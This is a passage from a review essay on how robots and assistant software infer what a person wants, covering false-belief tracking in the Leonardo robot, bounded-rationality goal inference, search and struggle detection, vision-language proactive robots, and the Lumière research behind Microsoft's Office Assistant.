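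4. Two actors saw the snacks being hidden, but only the second saw the swap. The first came back and tried the box that had held the cookies, wanting cookies (4a). The second later tried the same box, wanting the chips that were now in it (4b).

The last task is the most demanding, because two people do the same thing to the same box for different reasons.

### How the robot kept track of who saw what

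Leonardo kept one record of where everything was and a separate record of what each person had seen. To update a person's record, it converted the positions of objects to that person's point of view and left out anything outside their field of vision or hidden behind something else. The field of vision was a cone based on the person's position and the direction they were facing.

The robot did not change its record of the person's beliefs while the person was out of the room. When the person returned and could see that the boxes were closed, the robot added that to the record. The person could not see inside the boxes, so the record still listed the cookies as being in the original box. The record therefore came to include the person's false belief without a special rule for false beliefs.

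Leonardo inferred the goal by comparing the person's movements with movements it could make itself. A hand reaching towards a lock matched its own action for unlocking. The researchers had specified which actions make others possible, so that unlocking a box lets someone open it, and opening it lets them take the food. Leonardo followed this chain from the lock to the food and used the person's record to work out which food they expected to find. If several next steps were possible, it stopped at the last goal that was clear.

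Leonardo then switched to its own record, which showed where the cookies really were, and looked for a way to help. Its hands were not dexterous enough to pass a packet, so the researchers gave it a remote control that opened two small boxes near the actor, one with cookies and one with chips. They also tested the robot without the remote control, when it could only point.

### What the robot and the people did

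Twenty people aged 18 to 65 did the same tasks. They had a packet of each snack beside them and could hand over only one per task. They were not allowed to speak to the actor, but could point or make other gestures.

| Task | People who offered the right snack | People who offered the wrong snack | Leonardo with the remote control | Leonardo without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No swap | 16 of 20 | 2 | Right snack | Did nothing, as the actor was at the right box |
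| 2. Swap unseen by the actor | 14 of 20 | 3 | Right snack | Pointed to where the snack was |
| 3. Key in a third box | 13 of 20 | 0 | Right snack | Pointed to the useful key |
| 4a. Actor who missed the swap | 14 of 20 | 0 | Right snack | Pointed to where the snack was |
| 4b. Actor who saw the swap | 13 of 20 | 4 | Right snack | Did nothing, as the actor was at the right box |

Leonardo chose correctly every time, but this does not mean that it understood people better than the participants did. In the third task, five people who offered no snack pointed to the right box, lock or key instead, which was almost as useful as handing over the chips. Several participants also said they found it hard to remember where the snacks were and who had seen what, which is easy for a computer. Breazeal and colleagues list one outcome for each task and condition and do not say how many times they ran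 each one, so the robot's reliability is unknown.

The conditions were also very favourable. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the objects and on the actors' headbands and gloves to within millimetres, so Leonardo did not have to recognise a hand, a lock or a bag of chips in an ordinary camera image. There were only two snacks, and each main box held one of them. If a person were searching a kitchen drawer of thirty things, knowing what they believed was inside would still leave thirty candidates for what they want.

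The researchers had also written the robot's knowledge about locks, keys and boxes by hand. For example, Leonardo matched a lock to a box by checking whether the lock was within 20 centimetres of the hasp. The system settled on one explanation at a time, and Breazeal and colleagues noted that more complex surroundings would require it to keep several explanations and their probabilities. Leonardo's success therefore shows that the reasoning works when the robot has the right information, but not that a robot could get that information in an ordinary home.

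### Why a dead end can look like a different goal

The actors in the Leonardo experiment had sensible plans, but they opened the wrong box because they did not know the snacks had been moved. People also fail when they know all the relevant facts, because they do not think far enough ahead. For example, someone who steps outside to collect a parcel may let the front door lock behind them with the keys still indoors.

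A person pushing at a door that has locked behind them obviously wants to get back inside. A model that assumes nearly optimal behaviour would infer that they wanted to be outside, because someone who wanted to get back in would not have let the door close.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem in a computer maze. A character wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the character wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second.

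An example with invented numbers shows how the inference goes wrong. Suppose the character's goal can only be the red gem or a yellow gem that needs no key, and the robot initially gives each a probability of 50%. The character can unlock the first door, fetch more keys or walk to the yellow gem.

- If it wants the yellow gem, the shortest route takes 6 steps when it goes straight there, 8 when it unlocks the door first and 10 when it fetches keys first. With β at 1 in the inverse planning formula, there is a 12 per cent chance that it unlocks the door.
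- If it wants the red gem, it can succeed by fetching more keys first. Unlocking the door now uses up a key it needs and puts the gem permanently out of reach. The cost is therefore infinite, and the formula gives this action a probability of zero.
- The character unlocks the door. The robot compares 12 per cent with zero and becomes certain that the character wants the yellow gem.

The model infers that the goal is the yellow gem, a poor explanation for unlocking the door, because it rules out the better explanation. Lowering β would not help, since an infinite penalty still gives a probability of zero. Versions that give failure a large but finite penalty make a less extreme error in the same direction.

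Now suppose that half the characters who want the red gem do not think beyond the first door and therefore unlock it. The robot then compares 50 per cent with 12 per cent and gives the red gem a probability of 81 per cent. The same action leads to a different probability because the robot's assumption about how far ahead the character plans has changed.

Alanqary and colleagues analysed 18 people's answers about a character in a maze. These people recognised that the character wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. But at that moment, the near-optimal model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised the probability of the yellow one.

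### A model of someone who plans a few steps ahead

This work builds on an approach that Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues developed in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their simulated person thinks ahead for a limited time, carries out the partial plan they have found, and plans again when they reach the end of it or something unexpected happens.

While planning, the person tends to explore situations that look promising. The probability of exploring a situation s further is:

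P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g)) / γ)

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching situation s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ determines how random the exploration is. The estimate can be wrong in a realistic way. For example, if it measures the distance to a gem but ignores locked doors, a spot just beyond the first door looks promising, and the person may use their only key to get there.

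The program that watches the person keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and updates their probabilities after every action. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it, so it does not have to calculate the best route to every goal in advance. In the harder examples, it could also bring back goals it had dropped too early.

In one example, the character wanted a blue gem, walked past two keys it needed and used its only key on the first door. The program identified the blue gem as the goal when the character turned towards that door. A standard near-optimal model still rated the red gem most likely after the key was gone. Another method, which assumed that every goal could still be reached, eventually rated all three gems equally likely.

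### How accurate and how fast it was

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on efficient and inefficient behaviour in four simulated worlds. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per action.

| Simulated world | Possible goals | Limited planner: correct | Near-optimal model: correct | Limited planner: seconds per action | Near-optimal model: seconds per action |
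|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The near-optimal model did no better than chance in the maze and the server world, mainly because it could not finish its calculations in worlds with so many possible situations. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how it handles dead ends. The researchers also tried a version that received the observed paths in advance, which no robot could have. After three quarters of the actions, that version was more accurate than the limited planner in all four worlds.

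The main advantage of the limited planner in these tests was therefore speed. The evidence that it also interprets failures better comes from the individual examples and a comparison with eight people. They watched ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The program's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the near-optimal model with advance information.

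Most of the inefficient behaviour in the accuracy tests came from the same kind of limited planner that the program assumed, which made the goals easier to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also recorded five people controlling the characters themselves. The program identified their goals 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. This is encouraging, but five people playing two simple games provide only a small sample of human error.

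Less than a second per action would be fast enough to follow someone opening drawers, while 28 seconds would not. These times come from a laptop in 2020, and newer hardware would shorten them, but a home has far more than 20 possible goals.

### Mistakes in the goal, the plan and the action

Alanqary and colleagues extended the model beyond poor planning to include temporary confusion about the goal and slips in carrying out an action. In a kitchen, someone might look for the bottle opener when they need the tin opener (confusion about the goal), put a stool where it blocks the cupboard they want to open (poor planning), or knock over the jar they are reaching for (a slip). These mistakes call for different help, even if the person ends up without the object each time.

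In their second experiment, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one example it wanted to spell "pear" but stacked "paer". The 27 people in the analysis recognised "pear" before the character corrected the mistake. The near-optimal model rated words such as "reap" as more likely, because they took fewer moves from the misspelled stack. The full model's inferences correlated with people's judgements at 0.86 in this experiment and 0.87 in the maze.

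The more elaborate model was not better for every kind of mistake. When characters in the maze took only a few false steps, models that treated all errors as random slips matched people slightly better. With the blocks, the near-optimal model also handled poor plans well, probably because the character corrected them after one or two moves. A robot therefore gains most from the more elaborate model when a mistake lasts a long time or cannot be undone.

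People could often infer the goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the blocks afterwards, participants noticed 70 per cent of the mistakes but correctly identified slips in action only 20 per cent of the time. A robot might likewise infer that someone wants the jar without identifying why they failed to get it. It could then fetch the jar, but it couldn't explain to the person how to reach it.

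These models allow for poor plans but leave out false beliefs, since they assume that the person knows where all the keys, doors and blocks are. The earlier robot Leonardo could handle false beliefs but assumed that the person would plan sensibly based on them. Someone tugging at a locked box may have the wrong key and also be wrong about what is inside. To help, a robot would have to consider both possibilities together, and its designers would still have to describe in advance what keys, locks and boxes do.

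## Recognising learned patterns of search and struggle

Someone looking for a book goes to the shelves and the coffee table, while someone looking for a screwdriver goes to the toolbox. A system trained on enough searches of both kinds can distinguish the two by where people stop. Its designers don't have to describe what keys, locks and boxes do, or choose a model of how people plan.

The best argument for this approach is that the examples it learns from already reflect people's beliefs. People search the shelves because they believe books are there, so a system can learn where they search without representing the belief. This works even when the belief is false, because someone who does not know that the book has slipped behind the sofa will still search the shelves, and the system will still infer that they want a book.

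Examples also contain habits that a model that assumes rational behaviour would treat as mistakes. If people often look for their glasses in the fridge, the system can learn this without an explanation. Comparing a search with stored patterns also takes less computation than planning on the person's behalf.

The argument is weaker when the person's belief is unusual. Someone who has just heard that the scissors are in the bathroom will walk straight there, and the path will look like a search for plasters.

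### Telling a book search from a screwdriver search

In 2011, Xie and colleagues tested this approach in a mock apartment of 42 by 28 feet (about 13 by 8.5 metres), using four colour cameras and two depth cameras. Three of the eight participants were colleagues who knew the room, and the other five received a short description of it. Each person searched five times for a book and five times for a screwdriver, which the researchers placed at random in plausible locations. For each object, they used 24 of the 40 searches to train the system and the other 16 to test it.

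The system recorded where the person was and how fast they were moving. It first separated pauses from walking, because people tend to pause where they think the object might be. To do this, it used K-means clustering to group recorded points with similar positions and speeds. It treated groups with an average speed above a set threshold as walking and the other groups as pauses.

The researchers then described each kind of search with a hidden Markov model. This assumes that the person moves between search places, such as the bookcase and the table, which the system cannot observe directly. It can observe only the person's position, and someone standing between the table and the couch could be searching either. The model therefore needs three sets of probabilities: where a search begins, where the person goes from each place, and which positions the cameras record while the person searches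 there. Together they give the likelihood of a whole search:

P(O | λ) = Σ p(x₁) × p(o₁ | x₁) × ∏ₜ [ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) × p(oₜ | xₜ) ]

Here λ is the model for one object, O is the series of recorded positions o₁ to o_T, and x₁ to x_T are the places the person may have been searching. The product runs from the second step to the last, and the sum covers every possible series of places.

The Baum-Welch algorithm finds the probabilities from the training searches. It starts with rough values, uses them to estimate which place the person was searching at each moment, and recalculates the values from those estimates. It repeats the last two steps until the values barely change. Nobody has to label the places by hand, because the algorithm estimates them.

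Xie and colleagues trained one model on the book searches and another on the screwdriver searches. To identify the target of a new search, the system computes how likely that search is under each model and chooses the object whose model gives the higher likelihood. This is Bayes' rule with equal priors, using likelihoods learned from examples instead of derived from a model of planning.

Suppose the cameras show clearly which place a person is searching. In this example, which uses invented numbers, people looking for a book start at the table 40 per cent of the time and go from there to the bookcase 60 per cent of the time. For a screwdriver, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Searching the table and then the bookcase therefore has a likelihood of 0.24 under the book model and 0.02 under the screwdriver model, which makes the book 92 per cent probable. If the person then goes to the toolbox,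 a move that 5 per cent of book searchers and 70 per cent of screwdriver searchers make from the bookcase, the likelihoods become 0.012 and 0.014, making the screwdriver slightly more probable.

In this model, where the person goes next depends only on where they are now, so the system does not keep track of which places they have ruled out. For someone at the table, the predicted chance of going to the bookcase is the same whether they have searched it twice or not at all. A model of the person's beliefs has an advantage here.

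After 40 seconds, the system named the right object 75 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose with longer observation. Guessing between the two objects would be right 50 per cent of the time. If the 75 per cent figure comes from the 32 test searches, the system was right in 24 of them, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from 58 to 87 per cent. People also keep books and screwdrivers in different places, which makes them easier to tell apart than scissors and tape would be.

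The system may also do worse with new people. Each person searched five times per object, so the split into 24 training searches and 16 test searches must have put at least one person's searches in both sets.

### How much the guess helped

Xie and colleagues also measured how quickly a person and a robot found the object together. When the robot was given the target from the start, it gave lower priority to places the person had searched and avoided the place where it predicted they would go next. The pair took 137 seconds on average, compared with 212 seconds for a person alone and 176 for a person and robot searching independently.

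In a few searches, this coordination slowed the team because the person looked in the right place but missed the object, and the robot then avoided that place. Xie and colleagues suggest giving the robot a different model of how well each person observes, which would amount to estimating their overlooking rate.

When the robot had to infer the target, it waited 40 seconds before joining the search, and the team took 17 seconds longer than when the robot was told what to look for. Xie and colleagues report this as a 13.4 per cent increase, which implies a comparison time of about 127 seconds, matching the book searches. Even with the delay, the team was faster than a person and robot searching independently.

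The 17 seconds measure the time lost by waiting, however. Xie and colleagues do not report separate results for wrong guesses, which would happen in one search out of four at 75 per cent accuracy. They intended the robot to ask the person to confirm its guess first, unless it had already asked too many questions.

The researchers simulated the robot and replayed recordings of people, so nobody could follow the robot, get in its way or change plans because of it, as people could in a closed-loop evaluation. Every recording showed someone searching, so the study did not test whether the system could distinguish searching from tidying up or laying the table.

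### Looking at things that resemble the target

When a person pauses at a toolbox during a search, a robot can narrow the target down to things people keep in one. The person's gaze may narrow it further, because people tend to look at objects that resemble the one they are searching for. Researchers study this through fixations, the brief moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

*Prediction of Search Targets From Fixations in Open-World Settings* (2015) summarises early work in which Zelinsky and colleagues asked people to find teddy bears or butterflies among similar-looking objects, and predicted their eye movements. They later did the reverse, predicting the target's category from the fixations. In *Visual Decoding of Targets During Visual Search From Human Eye Fixations* (2017), Sattar, Fritz and Bulling went further and produced a picture of the target from the fixations of 14 people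 who had searched for items of clothing in collages.

*What am I Searching for* (2020) presents InferNet, a method that infers what a person wants using only their fixations on wrong objects before they find the right one. It relies on what a neural network has learned about how objects look. InferNet could predict the targets in two search tasks without retraining for either. A robot would need this ability because nobody can record training searches for every object in a home.

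This inference complements the one in the corkscrew example, where leaving an object in the drawer was evidence that the person didn't want it. If someone looks at a knife and then a letter opener, and takes neither, they probably want something else that is long and metallic, such as scissors.

Not every fixation is informative, though. *Disentangling top-down vs. bottom-up and low-level vs. high-level influences on eye movements* (2018) compared people searching the same pictures for different targets. Where people looked when searching for one target helped predict where they looked when searching for another, so some parts of a picture attract the eyes whatever a person is looking for. A brightly coloured bowl on a kitchen counter might do the same, so a robot should give little weight to a glance at it.

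People in these experiments could see all the candidates in a picture. Someone standing in front of closed drawers sees only the drawer fronts, which look no more like scissors than tape. Gaze can reveal more once the drawer is open, within the limits of the eye tracker.

### Detecting struggle in video

Other researchers have studied how to recognise when a person is having difficulty, which a robot could use to decide whether to help at all. For *Are you Struggling?* (2024), Feng, Wray and colleagues collected 5.1 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Twenty-four people assembled plumbing pipes, 20 of them also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked discs, and 29 people pitched a tent.

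The researchers cut the videos into ten-second clips, partly because Warneken and Tomasello had found that toddlers usually help within ten seconds. An expert and 15 or 20 online workers rated each clip on a four-point scale from definitely not struggling to definitely struggling. Signs of struggle included shaky hands, pauses, dropped items and repeated actions. The researchers then trained several neural networks to reproduce the expert's ratings.

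The table shows how often each method agreed with the expert on whether the person was struggling. The first column of figures gives the score for always choosing the more common answer, and the second gives the score for the online workers' most common rating.

| Activity | Always the same answer | Online workers | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling pipes | 63% | 81% | 79% |
| Pitching a tent | 55% | 73% | 70% |
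| Tower of Hanoi | 80% | 84% | 88% |

The best networks agreed with the expert about as often as ordinary observers did. The network's 88 per cent agreement on the Tower of Hanoi is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the same answer would have scored 80 per cent. The expert was an onlooker, and the participants did not rate their own difficulty, so nobody knows how often the expert was right.

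The networks relied heavily on movement. Their accuracy dropped when they were given only one frame, and it fell to about the level of random guessing when the researchers shuffled the frames of a clip. Networks trained on shuffled frames did better, but still worse than those given the frames in order. This makes sense, since a photograph of a hand on a tent pole does not show whether the person is inserting the pole for the first time or the fifth.

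### Does struggle look the same in a new task?

A home robot will meet tasks that are not in its training videos. In *EvoStruggle*, Feng, Wray and Mayol-Cuevas (2025) tested this with a much larger collection of 61.68 hours of video from 76 people who tied knots, folded origami, solved tangram puzzles or shuffled cards. Each activity included four or five tasks, such as tying different knots, and participants did each task five times.

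This time, the networks had to find when each struggle began and ended. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a network finds more of the labelled struggles with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if it overlaps enough with a labelled struggle, and the researchers averaged the scores for three levels of required overlap. The table shows the best of three networks in each case. Random guesses scored below 6 per cent in every case.

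| Activity | Trained on the same tasks | Tested on a new task | Tested on a new activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying knots | 42% | 37% | 25% |
| Origami | 32% | 27% | 12% |
| Tangram puzzles | 45% | 39% | 27% |
| Shuffling cards | 60% | 35% | 13% |
| Average | 45% | 35% | 19% |

Some signs of struggle therefore carry over from one activity to another, but with much less accuracy, because the same behaviour can mean different things and some signs are specific to one activity. When someone is tying a knot, repeating an action often means they are stuck, but people shuffle cards repeatedly on purpose. When they do struggle with shuffling, they tend to drop cards, which has no counterpart in the other activities. A network without information about the activity could easily misclassify both the repeated shuffling and the dropped cards.

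The scoring is somewhat strict for a robot's purposes, since a robot rarely needs to detect the exact second when a struggle began. On new activities, the best networks scored between 29 and 50 per cent when only a loose overlap was required, and between 1 and 9 per cent under the strictest requirement.

The participants were also mostly beginners, and they struggled for 46 per cent of the recorded time. People at home probably struggle much less often with familiar tasks, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a detector is right 80 per cent of the time, both when a person is struggling and when they are not. If the person struggles 5 per cent of the time, only about one alarm in six will be correct.

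These networks analysed complete videos, whereas a robot has to respond while the person is still working. *From Detection to Anticipation* (2025) adapts two existing video networks to detect a struggle from the video so far, and to predict one shortly before it starts. Predicting a struggle would give the robot time to come over, though the robot might also interrupt someone who would have managed alone.

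Even a perfect struggle detector would not identify the object a person is looking for. Feng and colleagues knew what their participants were trying to do because they had set the tasks, but a robot that detects someone struggling with a locked box still has to work out what the person wants from the box.

### Inferring a need from a single picture

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It can suggest what a person wants without training on examples of that task, because it has already learned from a vast collection of pictures and text that, for example, people who eat very spicy food may want a drink.

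*AToM-Bot* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) used such a model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, to control a one-armed mobile robot. From a single picture, the model described the person's face, posture and surroundings, inferred the person's feelings and needs, and proposed an action for the robot. The researchers staged 16 scenes, including someone tired at work and someone struggling to balance in a yoga pose, and asked 118 people aged 18 to 33 to rate the results.

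The raters scored the inferred needs 6.42 out of 7 on average, although the paper's abstract gives 6.19. The robot carried out its plans successfully 69 per cent of the time. But the researchers assumed that every scene contained a need visible in one picture, and that the solution was nearby. The ratings therefore show that people found the model's suggestions sensible when help was needed, but not whether the robot could recognise that someone needed nothing.

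A single picture also leaves out movement over time, which Feng and colleagues found most useful. A person at an open drawer might be starting a search, ending one or putting away a spoon.

### A robot that compares before and after

In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model two pictures instead of one. Their small robot arm watches a table from above and offers help after a person changes something on it. In one task, the person adds a number block to an unfinished sum and the robot supplies the missing block. In another, the person sorts three of four fruits and vegetables onto two mats and the robot sorts the fourth. In the last, the person puts down a peeler and the robot moves a potato to the cutting board.

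A depth camera triggers the process by measuring the height of everything on the table. When more than about 1 per cent of this height map changes and the change persists for several measurements, the robot infers that the person is doing something. It then waits until the table has been still for 0.7 seconds, checks that the changed area is stable, and calls the model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

The model receives pictures taken before and after the person's action, with each object numbered in the second. Its instructions are to anticipate the person's next move and carry it out if it is unambiguous, and otherwise to wait. It can choose to pick up an object, place it relative to another, or wait. The robot's software turns the chosen object numbers into positions and movements.

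As the model writes out its reasoning, a program tracks which object it proposes to move. If the model names the same object three times in a row, the program stops the reasoning and selects that object. If the model finishes without settling on an object, the robot shows the person the candidates and lets them choose one or tell it to wait.

Liu and colleagues compared this with two versions in which the person also gave an instruction. One instruction stated the exact rule, such as working out the sum and moving the answer to the end. The other gave only a general goal, such as completing the equation together. The table shows how often each version responded appropriately.

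| Situation | Events | No instruction | General goal | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One helpful action was clearly right | 120 | 95.0% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Helping and waiting were both acceptable | 90 | 82.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Only waiting was right | 60 | 76.7% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

In the first situation, the robot did about as well without an instruction as with one. Its 95 per cent success rate includes nine events in which the person had to choose from the menu, so it succeeded on its own 87.5 per cent of the time. All six failures occurred in the sorting task, where the model sometimes chose the right object but put it in the wrong place.

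When the researchers called the model every two seconds instead of after a completed change, appropriate responses fell to 27.5 per cent, because the pictures often showed the person in the middle of an action. Leaving out the "before" picture reduced them less, to 84.2 per cent. The model then often waited when it should have helped, because it could no longer identify what the person had just done.

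The last row of the table is more relevant to an ordinary home, where most of what people do calls for no help. When the robot should have done nothing, it still moved something nearly one time in four. For example, it picked up an object near a scoop, although the scoop was no use for any of the objects. The rule that stops the reasoning early may contribute to this, because the model can no longer choose to wait once the program has selected an object.

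An earlier version, described in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), showed the same weakness. The robot completed the sum in 19 of 20 trials when the right block was available, but correctly waited in only 12 of 20 when it was not. In most failures, the model inferred some other goal, such as tidying the table, and proposed moving blocks the person had just put down.

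### A search that changes nothing

These robots discard most of the cues from a search. If a person lifts a cloth, finds nothing underneath and puts it back, the table looks the same as before, so the later version finds no changed area and goes back to watching without calling the model. The same happens in much of a kitchen search, when the person opens a drawer, takes nothing and closes it again.

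Failed attempts are a problem for the same reason. If someone tugs at a locked box for half a minute and it stays locked, the two still pictures show no change unless the box has moved. Even when something does change, the model receives only those two pictures, which leave out the pauses, the glances, the repeated tugs and the order in which the person tried things.

A designer could have the system list every drawer the person opens, including those from which they take nothing. The model could then reason about a series of places, much as Xie and colleagues' system did. Other researchers have tested language models on descriptions or videos of whole household searches. However, comparing two pictures is quick and sufficient for a table where every useful action moves a block or a potato.

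### Learning one person's habits

Even a visible change can mean different things. A person who puts out a mug may want coffee or hot water for tea, and an empty bowl on the table may need to be filled with cereal or washed. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having a robot learn one person's routine.

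Researchers filmed the same person having breakfast at a desk on five days. For each second of video, they labelled which of six tasks the robot should do, such as bringing the milk or throwing away a used wipe, or whether it should do nothing. At the end of each day, a vision-language model reviewed the video and wrote notes on what it had learned about the stages of the routine, the cues in each stage and the help that suited them. The next day, the model read these notes while it watched.

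Without notes, the model almost never recognised when to bring the milk. With notes, it recognised none of the right moments on the first day, 87 per cent on the second and 69 per cent on the fifth. Over the five days, the average delay before it proposed the right help fell from about five seconds to one.

Lee and colleagues also tested the earlier event-driven method of Liu and colleagues on these recordings. Depending on the task and the day, it proposed the right help in only 0 to 10 per cent of the seconds when help was due. This scoring puts the method at a disadvantage because it responds once after a change, while the label may last 30 seconds. On the first four days, its score for throwing away the wipe was about what one correct proposal per day would give, and one might have been enough. But it did not propose bringing the milk on any of the five days.

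These results support the argument that a system can learn from a few examples what general knowledge leaves out. But when the person switched to a different routine, the old notes at first made the model worse at recognising when to help than it was with no notes. One evening's update largely corrected this. Searching for a lost object also often breaks routine, so notes about a normal breakfast may be little help in predicting where the person will look for missing scissors.

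The model with notes also produced more false alarms, for instance when the person briefly handled a familiar object without taking the usual next step. Lee and colleagues point out that asking the person would often be better in such cases, but their robot could not ask.

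## Leaving the goal to the person, and asking when unsure

A person looking for scissors knows they want scissors. After watching for 40 seconds, the system that Xie and colleagues built in 2011 could tell a search for a book from one for a screwdriver three times out of four. Asking "Are you looking for the book?" takes about two seconds, and a truthful answer leaves no doubt.

Under Bayes' rule, a truthful answer to the robot's question is unusually strong evidence. If the robot asks whether a person wants the scissors, someone who does will say yes, while someone who wants the tape won't. People looking for either item are about equally likely to open kitchen drawers, so seeing that barely helps the robot tell which one they want.

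An open question such as "What are you looking for?" also works when the object isn't on the robot's list of candidates, because the person can name it.

Asking also leaves the decision with the person. They can say they want the scissors but would rather find them alone. The robot may not detect this preference even when it has inferred the goal correctly.

### Control or delegation

Software designers argued about the same choice long before household robots could fetch objects. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), Ben Shneiderman defended software that people operate themselves, while Pattie Maes defended "agents", programs that learn a user's interests and act on them without being asked.

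Shneiderman wanted software to respond at once to small actions that users could reverse. He argued that people stay in control of a program and take responsibility for the result when they can predict what it will do. They tend to switch off programs they cannot predict, even ones that might have helped. He cited aircraft cockpits and nuclear power station control rooms, where operators disengage automatic systems whose behaviour they are unsure of. He also thought that people want to feel they did the job themselves.

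Maes replied that people have too much to keep track of and too little time or training to do it all. She would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface, because she did not want to spend her time on cars. An agent can also mention something the user would never have thought to ask about, such as a web page on scuba diving two links away from the current page.

By the end, they agreed on much. Maes said that agents should complement software that people control directly, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted automation that worked out of sight, as long as what the user saw stayed predictable. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the users they had in mind. He mostly described professionals working with well-organised data, while she described untrained people using the disorderly, constantly changing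 World Wide Web.

A home has something of both. The person knows the kitchen better than the robot does, but things move around and nobody keeps an index. Maes also said she had chosen applications in which mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm. A robot that brings the wrong object can take it back, which is close to the reversible action Shneiderman asked for, but it cannot undo cutting open the wrong parcel.

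Shneiderman's position does not directly support a robot that asks questions, however. He was sceptical of talking to computers because speaking uses the same short-term memory that people need to solve problems, while pointing interferes with it less. Someone searching a kitchen has to remember which drawers they have tried, and a spoken question may make them forget.

### What patients and carers want

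Surveys can partly answer whether people want a robot to wait for instructions. For *Challenges for Service Robots* (2017), Korchut, Szklener and colleagues surveyed 83 people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, 81 carers and 100 medical staff in Lublin and Barcelona.

Fifty-two per cent of patients considered finding things they are looking for a high priority, compared with 43 per cent of carers and 45 per cent of staff. It was one of only six functions that more than half of the patients rated this highly. Among all respondents, the share ranged from 25 per cent in Poland to 54 per cent in Spain. Patients preferred simple voice commands (61 per cent) to a touch screen (30 per cent) for operating a robot.

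The respondents thought the robot should act by itself when safety was at stake, for example by calling for help after a fall. They wanted it to prepare food, carry heavy things and help with dressing only on demand. Korchut and colleagues do not report which people preferred for finding lost objects, so the survey supports a robot that helps with searches but does not show whether it should wait to be asked.

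Carers and staff thought that the robot should start mental and physical exercises by itself, whereas patients favoured exercises on demand by about 60 to 40. Most respondents were imagining a robot when they answered. More than 80 per cent accepted the idea of a robot as a carer, but only about half were ready to have one now.

### Searching through menus for a command

The same cues that suggest a search in a kitchen also appear on a computer screen. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how researchers at Microsoft tried to infer from such cues when Excel users needed help, and with what.

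They first tested whether people could do it. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks while Excel experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was following them. The experts did not know what the tasks were.

The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it difficult and were sometimes confused at first. The researchers had introduced the system as experimental, but wrong advice still did more damage than they expected. Users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts gave advice less often and began it with "if you are trying to". A household robot could make the same mistake if it handed someone a corkscrew and took their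 puzzled inspection of it as a sign that they had wanted one.

From these sessions, Horvitz and colleagues drew up several kinds of cue:

- Searching, such as opening one menu after another, scrolling through text or clicking on parts of the screen that do nothing.
- Pausing suddenly after a period of activity, or slowing down markedly.
- Undoing an action, or closing a dialog box soon after opening it without using anything in it.
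- Dwelling on one object or passage.
- Taking a long route to a result that a shortcut would have produced.

Closing an unused dialog box is the counterpart of opening a drawer and taking nothing.

### How Lumière computed the need

The program received a stream of raw events, such as mouse movements and menu openings, and had to turn them into cues like these. The researchers wrote a small language to do this. One operator detected that a set of events had happened in a given order within a certain time, and another detected that the user had done nothing for at least a given number of seconds.

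The cues then went into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each link means that one variable affects the probability of another. In one part of the network, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user would welcome help. A user who needs help is more likely to pause and to search through menus, but a distraction can also cause a pause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user needs help 20 per cent of the time. They pause 60 per cent of the time when they need help and 20 per cent when they do not. They search several menus 50 per cent of the time when they need help and 10 per cent when they do not. A pause alone raises the probability that they need help to 43 per cent. If they also search several menus, it rises to 79 per cent, assuming each cue depends only on whether they need help.

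Old cues should count for less, since a menu search from several minutes ago may relate to a problem the user has since solved. Experts therefore specified how long each cue kept its full weight and how fast it then faded, sometimes as a half-life measured in the number of later user actions.

The prototype distinguished about 40 problems a user might have. It calculated the probability of each one and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. If the user typed a question, the program combined evidence from its words with evidence from the user's actions. Otherwise it kept monitoring the user's actions, and opened a small window with suggestions only when the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold. In one demonstration, the window opened after a user looked through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

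Users could change the threshold with a slider in the window. If they ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared, and it did not come back until the most likely problems had changed.

### What became of it in the Office Assistant

This research later led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, whose default character was an animated paperclip nicknamed Clippy. The Assistant covered far more goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but in less depth. It did not track the user's expertise, considered only a few recent actions, and ignored those actions when the user typed a question. Microsoft also left out the calculation of whether the user wanted help, and the Bayesian part of the Assistant gave its results only when the user asked for them.

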